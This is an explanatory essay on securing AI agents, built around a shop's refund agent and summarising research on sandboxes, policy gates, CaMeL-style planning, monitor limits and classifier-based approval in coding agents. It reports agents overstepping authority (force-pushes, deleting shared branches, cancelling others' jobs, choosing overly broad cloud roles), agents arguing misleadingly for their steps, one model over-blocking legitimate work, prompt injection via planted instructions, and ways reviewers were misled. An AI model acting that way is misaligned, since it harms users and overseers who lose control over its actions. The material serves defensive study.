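Isolation can hide the agent from the people responsible for security. Many companies install software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. The virtual machine that confines Cowork also prevents this software from inspecting what the agent is doing. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. Buyers may also find it hard to judge how secure the isolation is. Willison (2026), a software developer, complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them.

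Building a barrier from scratch has its own risk. Across Anthropic's three products, the widely used isolation software held, while the network filter Anthropic wrote itself let the files out. Anthropic says the standard parts held because they had already survived years of attacks. This evidence comes from a handful of incidents at one company, but it fits Anderson's 1972 view that a security mechanism should be small enough to test fully. Owners can't avoid custom parts entirely. Anthropic repaired its filter by adding another custom filter, because only software inside the virtual machine could identify which requests belonged to the session. The shop should use standard software where it can and test its own code most thoroughly.

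### The refund agent's access

In the shop's original setup, the agent's login gave it access to every order in the database and a payment account holding $500,000, and let it email any address. To limit this access, the shop has customers log in and select an order before they describe the problem. The customer's login then determines which order the agent can open, so naming a neighbour's order in the message has no effect.

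A small program outside the agent issues a credential for that claim, which expires after 30 minutes or when the claim closes. With it, the agent can:

- read the order, its delivery record and the customer's photos, but not the home address;
- request a refund on that order, within the refund rule;
- send a standard email to the address on the order;
- pass the claim to staff.

The agent can't edit or delete orders, and its sandbox has no general internet access. The refund limits, price records and logs belong to accounts the agent has no credentials for.

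The shop also keeps the money for refunds in a separate account, which it tops up to $15,000 each morning. The daily cap already limits payouts to that amount, but the program that enforces the cap could fail. If it did, the agent still couldn't spend more than the $15,000 in the account before the next top-up.

This arrangement won't work for some honest customers, such as someone who received the lamp as a gift and has no order to select. If 40 of the week's 1,000 claims need five minutes of staff time each, they cost the shop $100 a week. If claims failed at the 23% rate in Noyan's test, the cost would be $575, and the shop might be tempted to give the agent its old login back. It would be better for staff to check each such claim and add the missing order to that claim only. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise ties an agent's access to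 its current task and requires explicit authorisation for anything more.

On a claim for a $150 lamp, the agent can now pay out at most $150 and can expose only the customer's own order. Repeated mistakes could still use up the $15,000 daily limit, and someone still has to judge whether the lamp arrived broken.

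## Checking each action outside the model

The refund limits hold only if something applies them to every payment. In the shop, a policy check between the agent and the payment system does this.

### Propose, decide, execute

The model proposes a structured tool call, such as a $90 refund on the lamp order. A separate program then decides whether to allow it based on the operation, its values and the context, such as which claim is open and how much the shop has already paid. Other software, which holds the payment credential, carries out the call only if the program allows it. The program doesn't read the agent's arguments for why a customer deserves an exception, so they can't affect the decision.

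Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give a formal version. Their "command gate" has a finite list of permitted action types, A, and a function

σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny.

Their theorem is that if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action that is outside A or for which σ returns "deny". "Correctly implemented" means that σ is deterministic (the same inputs always give the same answer), every action passes through it, and no language model takes part in the decision.

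The theorem adds little to its assumptions, since forbidden actions clearly can't happen if every action has to pass through a program that refuses them. It is useful because it shows an owner what to verify, which is a few facts about a short program instead of the behaviour of a very large model. The owner should also verify that the agent can't edit the context, such as the record of past refunds.

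The guarantee covers only whether an action is authorised. As Bhattarai and Vu point out, a user with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones. The shop's gate would let the agent refund a lamp that arrived in perfect condition, and it can't stop the agent from turning away an honest customer.

Bhattarai and Vu also argue that training can't provide the same guarantee. Because a model reads instructions and data together, a stranger could imitate any wording that marks the instructions as genuine. They only sketch a proof. They accept that training can make attacks much rarer, but claim it can't eliminate them.

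The objection Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously is that nobody can write a good enough gate, because it is impossible in general to decide whether an arbitrary series of actions is safe. They reply that a gate only has to enforce rules people specify, and that those rules can be cautious. This is fair, but they don't measure how much legitimate work such rules would block. They only propose targets, such as wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of harmless actions.

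### The refund rule as a program

The shop's rule for a single order fits in a few lines:

```
to decide refund(order, amount):
    if order is not the order on this claim: refuse
    if amount is zero or less: refuse
    total = refunds already issued on the order
          + refunds in progress on the order
          + amount
    if total > price paid: refuse
    if total > $100 and staff have not approved: ask staff
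    record this refund as in progress
    allow
```

The program finishes one request on an order before it starts the next, so two simultaneous requests can't both pass.

Suppose the lamp cost $150 and arrived with a cracked shade. The agent asks for $90. The customer then reports a scratched base, and the agent asks for another $90. When that request fails, it asks for $60.

| Request | Total on the order | Decision |
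|---|---|---|
| $90 | $90 | Allow |
| $90 | $180 | Refuse, because the total exceeds $150 |
| $60 | $150 | Ask staff, because the total exceeds $100 |

The first two requests are identical. Either would pass alone, but together they would pay out more than the lamp cost. A check based only on the current call would treat both the same way, so the program has to keep a record of what has already happened.

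### Rules with memory

Many of the rules that people write for agents need this kind of memory. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. It found 1,361 rules, of which 29% concerned a single event, such as one command, and 16% depended on earlier events, as in "run the full test suite before committing". In 81% of the projects, at least one rule depended on earlier events. Most of the remaining rules concerned the contents of files, and 17% concerned things like the agent's reasoning or style. Language models did the labelling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

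Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google that builds memory into its rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". An allowlist of tools would have to include both listing transactions and sending money, so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone. Sapien's rule instead describes a permitted sequence:

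list the transactions, then send money only to a sender, and only for an amount, that appears in last week's list.

Sapien represents such sequences as regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns, and adds conditions that refer to the results of earlier calls. Its engine tracks how far the agent has got and blocks any call that couldn't come next in a permitted sequence. The agent receives the reason, so it can try something else. If a condition needs interpretation, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, Sapien sends a model a yes-or-no question. Fooling that model satisfies only that condition, and the fixed parts of the rule still apply.

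Tiffany and colleagues tested the rules by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looking for any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal without breaking the rules. This is a harsher test than planting instructions and counting how often the agent obeys them, because the rules must stop the attack without any help from the model. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Sapien's rules excluded 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83–87% for an allowlist of tools.

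The advantage was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools the task required. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the allowlist ruled out 32.4%. On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message the agent wrote. The shop has the same problem with emails that the agent writes freely.

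Agents under Sapien completed almost as many tasks as unrestricted agents. They finished between one and five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks and came within 4% of the unrestricted success rate on Toolathlon. They were slower, averaging 679 seconds per Toolathlon task instead of 548, mostly because a model had to write the rules first.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, track what may have influenced each action as well as the order of events. Their system, FORGE, builds a graph of every message, tool call and result, with arrows from each event to the later ones that may depend on it. The owner writes rules in Datalog, a language for deriving conclusions from facts. One of them amounts to:

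deny an action if it sends something outside the organisation, untrusted material has influenced it, and it carries sensitive information.

Both labels pass along the arrows. If an agent reads a stranger's document and then a confidential file, any email it writes afterwards has both labels, and FORGE stops that email from being sent outside the organisation. Neither the use of the email tool nor a harmless-looking subject line is enough to judge whether a message is dangerous.

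FORGE guarantees that the agent follows the written policy if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the facts in the graph are accurate. The policy's author is responsible for choosing the right policy. In a test, a system of five medical research agents made 40 unauthorised requests for US drug-label data across 15 trials when unmonitored. FORGE stopped all such requests, and the system still answered all 15 questions correctly.

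FORGE reduced task completion much more on AgentDojo. Palumbo and colleagues tested it with a GPT-4o agent that had the user's request repeated after each batch of tool results. Without FORGE, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, and the agent completed 83.7% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. A FORGE policy based on the origin of each value cut attack success to 0.9% and task completion to 62.5%. A stricter policy cut them to 0.6% and 33.2%. The stricter policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted, whereas the first can still allow them if the user asked for the action and its target came from an acceptable source.

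FORGE lost about 21 percentage points of task success on a benchmark where Sapien lost at most five tasks out of 97. The studies used different models, so their results aren't directly comparable. But part of the gap may exist because Sapien used rules specific to each task, while FORGE applied one policy to all of them.

Checks on tool calls may detect that the agent has started a program but not what the program then does. ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built, applies its rules in the kernel, where it can follow every process the agent starts. This added between 1.9% and 8.4% to running time. ActPlane can still miss a different program that produces the same effect, and it doesn't inspect the contents of files. The refund agent can't run programs of its own, so the shop can manage with a check on each tool.

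### Planning before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind and others, prevents untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. It never reads the emails or web pages the task involves. A "quarantined" model reads those and extracts the values the program needs, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against the owner's rules.

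Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a message channel and tell him about a meeting at three. An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing it. The instruction might still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong address, but a rule can use the labels to block messages to any address from an untrusted source.

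Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the reduction in earlier AgentDojo evaluations as comparatively modest, but two later comparisons found a large one. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, completed 59 and let 24 attacks through. In tests for *Kairos* using GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks and 0.4% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 82.1% and 5.4% for Progent.

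Both comparisons come from researchers proposing alternatives to CaMeL. The SecureClaw team also ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may account for some of the failures. But the direction of the result makes sense, because CaMeL has to plan before it reads the data. In the expenses example, its plan might have had no step for the hotel cap. Planning first takes away some of the freedom that makes agents useful, though a refund agent would lose less because most claims follow the same few steps.

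Better models may reduce the performance penalty because they write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL, a version for agents that delegate work to other agents. They found that the penalty tended to fall as models became more capable, and that it was modest for the strongest ones.

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over from one agent to several. Text that the first agent treats as data can reach the second as part of its instructions, even when each agent follows the design correctly. To fix this, Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately. In its developers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. Losing the guarantee made little difference to the measured rate, though an attacker who knew about the gap might succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks did.

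### Who writes the rules

The shop's refund rule is short enough for one person to write and a colleague to check. A general assistant needs far more rules, and many depend on details that the people who wrote them left out. Zheng and colleagues found that 74% of the rules a computer could in principle observe relied on knowledge of the project or the current task, such as which command runs the tests.

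Alternatively, a model can translate a written policy into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method in which a model drafts rules in Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon. A program checks the draft for syntax errors and contradictions, other models compare it with the original policy, and the first model revises it.

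Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. They report that their translation covers substantially more of the rules than the 23 that other researchers had already coded by hand. They also had a model copy some rules from the earlier team's code, because the written policy didn't contain them. They then replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many the rules would have blocked.

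On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. On tasks designed to provoke violations, they blocked all such runs. A program that refused every change would have scored 100% on both sets of tasks, so these figures do not establish the broad coverage that Mondl and colleagues infer from them. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing to a record. A live agent might have met both requirements after a refusal and carried on, but these runs were recordings and could not respond to one.

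The paper doesn't report how often a Cedar rule differs from the sentence it was translated from, and its block rates don't measure this. Palumbo and colleagues, who also use models to translate policies, warn that the model may leave out a clause, add a rule nobody asked for or misstate a condition. They recommend checking that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule has a written requirement. The shop could also test the new code on last year's refunds, as it did with its own draft rule.

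Sapien goes further and has a model write new rules for every task. This looks circular: if a model can't be trusted to follow instructions, it seems odd to trust one to write the limits. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the rule-writing model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so instructions planted in an email can't reach it. It also has one well-defined job, which gives it less opportunity to drift than an agent has over dozens of steps. (If the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list on a web page, Sapien writes those rules after fetching the page, and then whoever controls the page can influence them.)

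These checks work well against hijacking and drift, but less well against misunderstanding. One kind of faulty rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database used "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, 16% of the attacks that remained possible were due to the model writing a looser rule than it could have, often by naming the right folder but not the right file. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" also produces a vague rule.

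The reply about planted instructions has a more basic problem for the shop, because Sapien assumes that whoever makes a request is entitled to decide what the agent should do. The refund agent's requests come from customers, some of whom want money the shop doesn't owe. If a model wrote the rules from a customer's message, the customer would in effect set the refund policy.

Having people set the upper limit removes much of the circularity. In the system that Millstone and colleagues describe, whoever is responsible for the data limits what any agent may do, and the rules for a particular agent can only tighten that limit. ActPlane likewise lets agents write rules for themselves but not weaken the ones they inherit. A badly written rule can then block useful work or fail to add protection, but it can't allow anything beyond the upper limit. The shop could let a model suggest extra restrictions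 for unusual claims, as long as the refund program still made the final decision.

### When checks help the agent succeed

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that safety did not come at the expense of useful work in a simulated airline's customer service, although the AgentDojo results suggest that it always does. The airline's booking tools accept any correctly formatted request, even one the written policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they examined, the agent left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

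The researchers added four simple checks, one of which blocked attempts to cancel bookings that weren't eligible for cancellation. The success rate of GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it completed in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%. A forbidden cancellation would have made the task fail, so blocking it gave the agent a chance to find a permitted solution.

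GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result is less certain, because the researchers didn't repeat it and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. But Palumbo and colleagues found a similar effect on the same airline tasks. With FORGE, the average success rate of three leading models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one did slightly worse.

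The gain largely disappeared in the benchmark's retail shop, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes. Reddy and colleagues measured a fall from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight retail tasks. The fall could be chance, and they attribute it largely to a bug in one of their checks. Palumbo and colleagues measured a rise from 86.3% to 87.4% on the full set. On BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, Reddy and colleagues' check blocked nothing in 200 entries, and success didn't improve.

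The individual checks also varied greatly in quality, which matters because a deterministic check repeats any mistake built into it. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something. The baggage check was right in only two of 42 cases, and success rose slightly when the researchers removed it.

The agent doesn't always recover after a refusal, either. On one airline task it kept triggering the same check and failed all five trials. Some of the gain may also have come from the explanation given with each refusal, since the researchers didn't test refusals without one. They also developed the checks on the same tasks they used to test them, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

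This suggests that the shop should put checks where a tool would otherwise accept a forbidden request, explain each refusal, and count the legitimate refunds that each check blocks. If a check crashes, the software should block the action by default, as Mondl and colleagues' system does, because the shop's program pays out money. The software in the airline experiment let the action through, which avoids spoiling a benchmark run.

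### What a monitor cannot enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any such check, however well it is written. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a single run of a program and stop it before a step that would break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE belongs to this tradition.

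A monitor has information only about what has happened so far in one run, so it is justified in stopping the run only if the next step would break the rule whatever came afterwards. The rule "Refunds never exceed the price paid" meets this condition. Once the agent has refunded $180 on a $150 lamp, no later action can undo the breach, so the monitor can safely block that refund.

"Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, a rule that something good must eventually happen. Even if a customer has waited three days, the agent might still reply tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Stopping the agent wouldn't help the customer either. Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for Sapien, which can't intervene if a planted instruction causes the agent to stop working. The shop can set a two-day deadline and have a timer pass unanswered claims to staff, but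 this requires a program that acts by itself as well as one that refuses requests.

Checking the plan before it runs avoids part of the problem. Nikolaou and colleagues add this step to CaMeL, whose privileged model writes the whole plan in advance. Their tool, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a simplified form and checks every path through it. It can confirm, for example, that any path that opens a security incident ticket later closes it. If a path doesn't, the tool shows it to the privileged model so that the model can repair the plan. The method only works for agents that plan everything first, and it rejects some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also can't ensure that the ticketing system is working when the agent tries to close the ticket.

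A monitor cannot enforce general rules about information flow, for a different reason. Suppose the shop wants the agent's emails to reveal nothing about other customers. An email reveals something about them if changing their data would have changed the email. Checking this requires comparing two possible runs, and the monitor observes only one.

Millstone and colleagues ran into this limit in their experiments. Their boundary could remove a protected value from everything the agent read during a run, but four of the agents' final answers still contained an exact protected value that the agents had never received and had reconstructed from other information. In another trial, information leaked through the number of records left after filtering.

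A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents many leaks, such as blocking all outside messages once an agent has read something confidential. Such a rule also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing. FORGE's stricter policy was of this general kind, which helps explain why its agent completed only a third of its tasks. The shop's solution, removing the agent's access to other customers' orders, interfered less with the agent's work.

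## Judging the actions that fixed rules cannot settle

A program can compare a refund with the price paid, but not with what the person giving the instruction meant. Suppose a clerk looks at the lamp with the cracked shade and tells the agent to "put this right". The agent could refund $40 for a new shade, or $90 to cover the inconvenience as well. Both amounts pass the refund rule, but the clerk may have meant only one of them.

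In a higher-stakes case described by Anthropic, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work within a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. A rule against deleting shared branches would have prevented the mistake, but it would also block users who do want shared branches deleted.

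Many of the rules people write for agents require judgment. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files. A classifier estimated that the product's built-in permission controls could express 16.6% of these rules, but a check by human annotators suggested that the true share was much lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect. Custom code can enforce more of the rules, especially for an agent with a narrow job, but a person or another system still has to judge the rest.

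### People as approvers

The person who gave the instruction seems the obvious judge. Claude Code originally asked its users before running commands or changing files, and they approved 93% of the requests. By August 2026 they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if one request in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of them. A better clue is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work. A plan sets out the whole approach at once, when the user is still thinking about the task. It also gives people more to disagree with, so many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety.

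Individual requests are often hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The agent's explanation helps little if people don't read it, and several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip the agent's reasoning or give up on it because there is too much.

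Reviewers' attention also seems to fade with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. The submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But the study had no measure of the code's quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved if the agents improved.

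People may not notice that they have stopped checking properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed these silent failures while feeling highly confident. A mistaken refund is also a silent failure, because the payment goes through without an error message.

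### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested human approval by planting dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

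The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers stopped. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. Each tester also faced only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking one person's attention over time. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this study, even though a classifier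 that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The study tested commands that anybody paying attention could have recognised as dangerous, and that choice matters most for the cases in this section. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the user knows which branches they meant, but the classifier has to guess. An attentive user therefore has an advantage that the study didn't measure.

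Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment's result, but only weakly, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work and a model graded the harm.

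Even allowing for all this, 13.6% is so low that an owner shouldn't rely on a person approving hundreds of routine actions to notice a bad one. The study is much weaker evidence against asking a person about a few important decisions.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, hands most approvals to a classifier. Anthropic's documentation sets out a fixed order for each action, with some exceptions:

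1. Claude Code applies the fixed rules, which can allow the action, refuse it or require a person's approval.
2. It lets through actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. A classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on everything else, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick judgement is to block, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
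5. If the answer is still to block, the action doesn't run. Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

An unattended run has no user to ask. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached the limit, but Claude now carries on without the blocked action.

The classifier returns an explanation so that the agent can recover from a false alarm with one more attempt instead of losing the whole task. In one internal case, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier flagged the mismatch between the request and the role. The task was legitimate, so the right response was to choose a narrower role rather than abandon the task.

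OpenAI's Codex has a similar system, which sends only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary to a separate reviewing agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so people faced three interruptions instead of 720.

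### What the judge should see

An agent trying to finish a task can argue persuasively for almost any step. It might write that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, or that a folder certainly belongs to the user. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's messages from the record before passing it to the classifier. The classifier gets the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, so it can compare the agent's next action with what somebody authorised.

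Anthropic also removes tool results from the classifier's input, because they could contain instructions planted by an outsider. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included both the agent's messages and the tool results. When Anthropic instead removed all three, including the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

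The drawback is that the classifier loses facts as well as arguments. If the agent proposes to cancel job 4417, the number doesn't show whose job it is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* by running a common checking procedure on nine models. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the cancellations outside that limit. Showing them the earlier tool results cut this to 4%.

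OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up for itself, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives it more facts but also more text that an agent or an outsider could use to influence it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, though they don't trace these failures to any particular input.

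A third option is to have ordinary software fetch the facts. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the answer, so the agent cannot misreport it.

The refund agent needs the same arrangement. The person or classifier judging a claim should see the photo, the courier's record and the shop's returns policy directly, not just the agent's note that the damage is "clearly genuine". The customer's message is a claim to check and doesn't count as permission.

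### Error rates when danger is rare

Anthropic published its first accuracy figures for auto mode by April 2026. The full system had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, and it missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.

The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. Nine misses give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and strengthened it after outside testers attacked it, so the current rates may be better.

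The two-stage design explains the balance between missed actions and false alarms. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. The slower judgement removed nearly all the false alarms but let through more of the overeager actions.

Suppose the classifier had the full system's error rates when checking the refund agent's tool calls, and that in a bad week ten of the agent's 5,000 calls were dangerous. The classifier would miss 17% of the ten, or about two, and block 0.4% of the 4,990 harmless calls, or about 20.

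| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | 20 | 4,970 | 4,990 |
| Total | 28 | 4,972 | 5,000 |

Only eight of the 28 blocks (29%) are correct, because even a 0.4% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones 499 to 1. With the quick filter alone, there would be about 424 false alarms, and only 2% of blocks would be correct.

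The share of blocks that are correct also falls as the agent misbehaves less, even if the classifier is just as accurate. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, the agent will make one such call every two weeks on average, but there will still be about 20 false alarms a week, so about 2% of the full system's blocks will be correct. A run of false alarms doesn't show that the classifier is useless, because the one correct block may prevent a much larger loss than the false alarms cause.

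It does need to keep most of these blocks away from staff. Reviewing 20 false alarms at five minutes each would cost only $50 a week, but people who find that nearly every warning is wrong will soon approve everything. Letting the agent try a safer route first, and involving a person only after repeated blocks, avoids most of these reviews.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The action is related to the request, but the user didn't ask for anything to be overwritten. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording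 the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Vague requests can push the miss rate far above 17%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Part of the reason was that more than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that it did examine. Ordinary work contains fewer such ambiguous requests, so the 81% and the 17% can both be right.

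Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. Switching to a stronger model left misses about the same for Codex and Qwen Code. Misses fell sharply for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the doubtful cases, which the product treats as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

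A better model didn't help, mainly because the necessary information was missing. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a request might ask the agent to remove old files without mentioning that only the user's own files could be removed. No judge could have inferred this restriction, but a cautious one could have asked for clarification.

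The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could touch, for example only files in the development area that belonged to Alex and to one named component. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms fell to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with these sentences, none of the 384 runs included an unauthorised action. This is probably close to the best case, because the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a busy user would leave things out.

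Some errors remained even with clear limits. Codex's reviewer separately rates how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. A judge should not approve an action that lacks permission, even if the harm would be small, because an agent could otherwise go well beyond its authority in a series of small steps.

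The target seems to be the most important detail for a user to specify. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of 69 software-operations tasks and let agents work without approval. When the request named its target exactly, the agent did what the user wanted and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the request used a phrase that fitted several things, such as "the old one", the figure was 8.6%. The agents were also almost as willing to act on a shared production system, where a mistake would spread, as on a contained one.

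The clerk in the shop can avoid the problem by writing "refund the cost of a new shade, up to $40". This takes a few seconds longer to write than "put this right" and gives the agent and its judge the same limit.

### What a request can and cannot authorise

Anthropic addresses the consent problem by requiring more specific permission for more dangerous actions. In auto mode, a user who wants a force-push has to ask for it and name the branch. Neither "clean up the repo" nor "you can force-push" is enough. The permission normally covers only one force-push. OpenAI similarly lets a Codex user override a refusal for one retry of exactly the same action, though the reviewer can refuse again.

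By default, auto mode's classifier is instructed never to approve certain categories of action, whatever the user writes. One is sending code or secrets to an unapproved outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own categories. A shop might add changing the account that refunds go to, since a customer with a good reason for the change can speak to staff.

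Consent makes no difference in a closed category, but a model still decides whether an action belongs in it, so the category is not an enforced limit. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic tells organisations to use an ordinary deny rule, which applies before the classifier runs. Limits that a user mentions in conversation are not enforced either. The classifier will apply an instruction such as "don't push until I've looked", but the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space.

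### Choosing a rule, a classifier or a person

Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, uses all three. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything inside it, and let the classifier judge actions within those limits. One engineer switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf, and he checks each review before it goes out.

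Rules are best for decisions a program can settle from reliable records. A classifier suits decisions that are too frequent for people to consider properly and where the owner can tolerate some misses. People should handle decisions that are rare and serious, that affect outsiders, or that depend on something only the people deciding know. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

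| Decision in the shop | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the refund exceed the price paid? | Rule | The payment records settle it |
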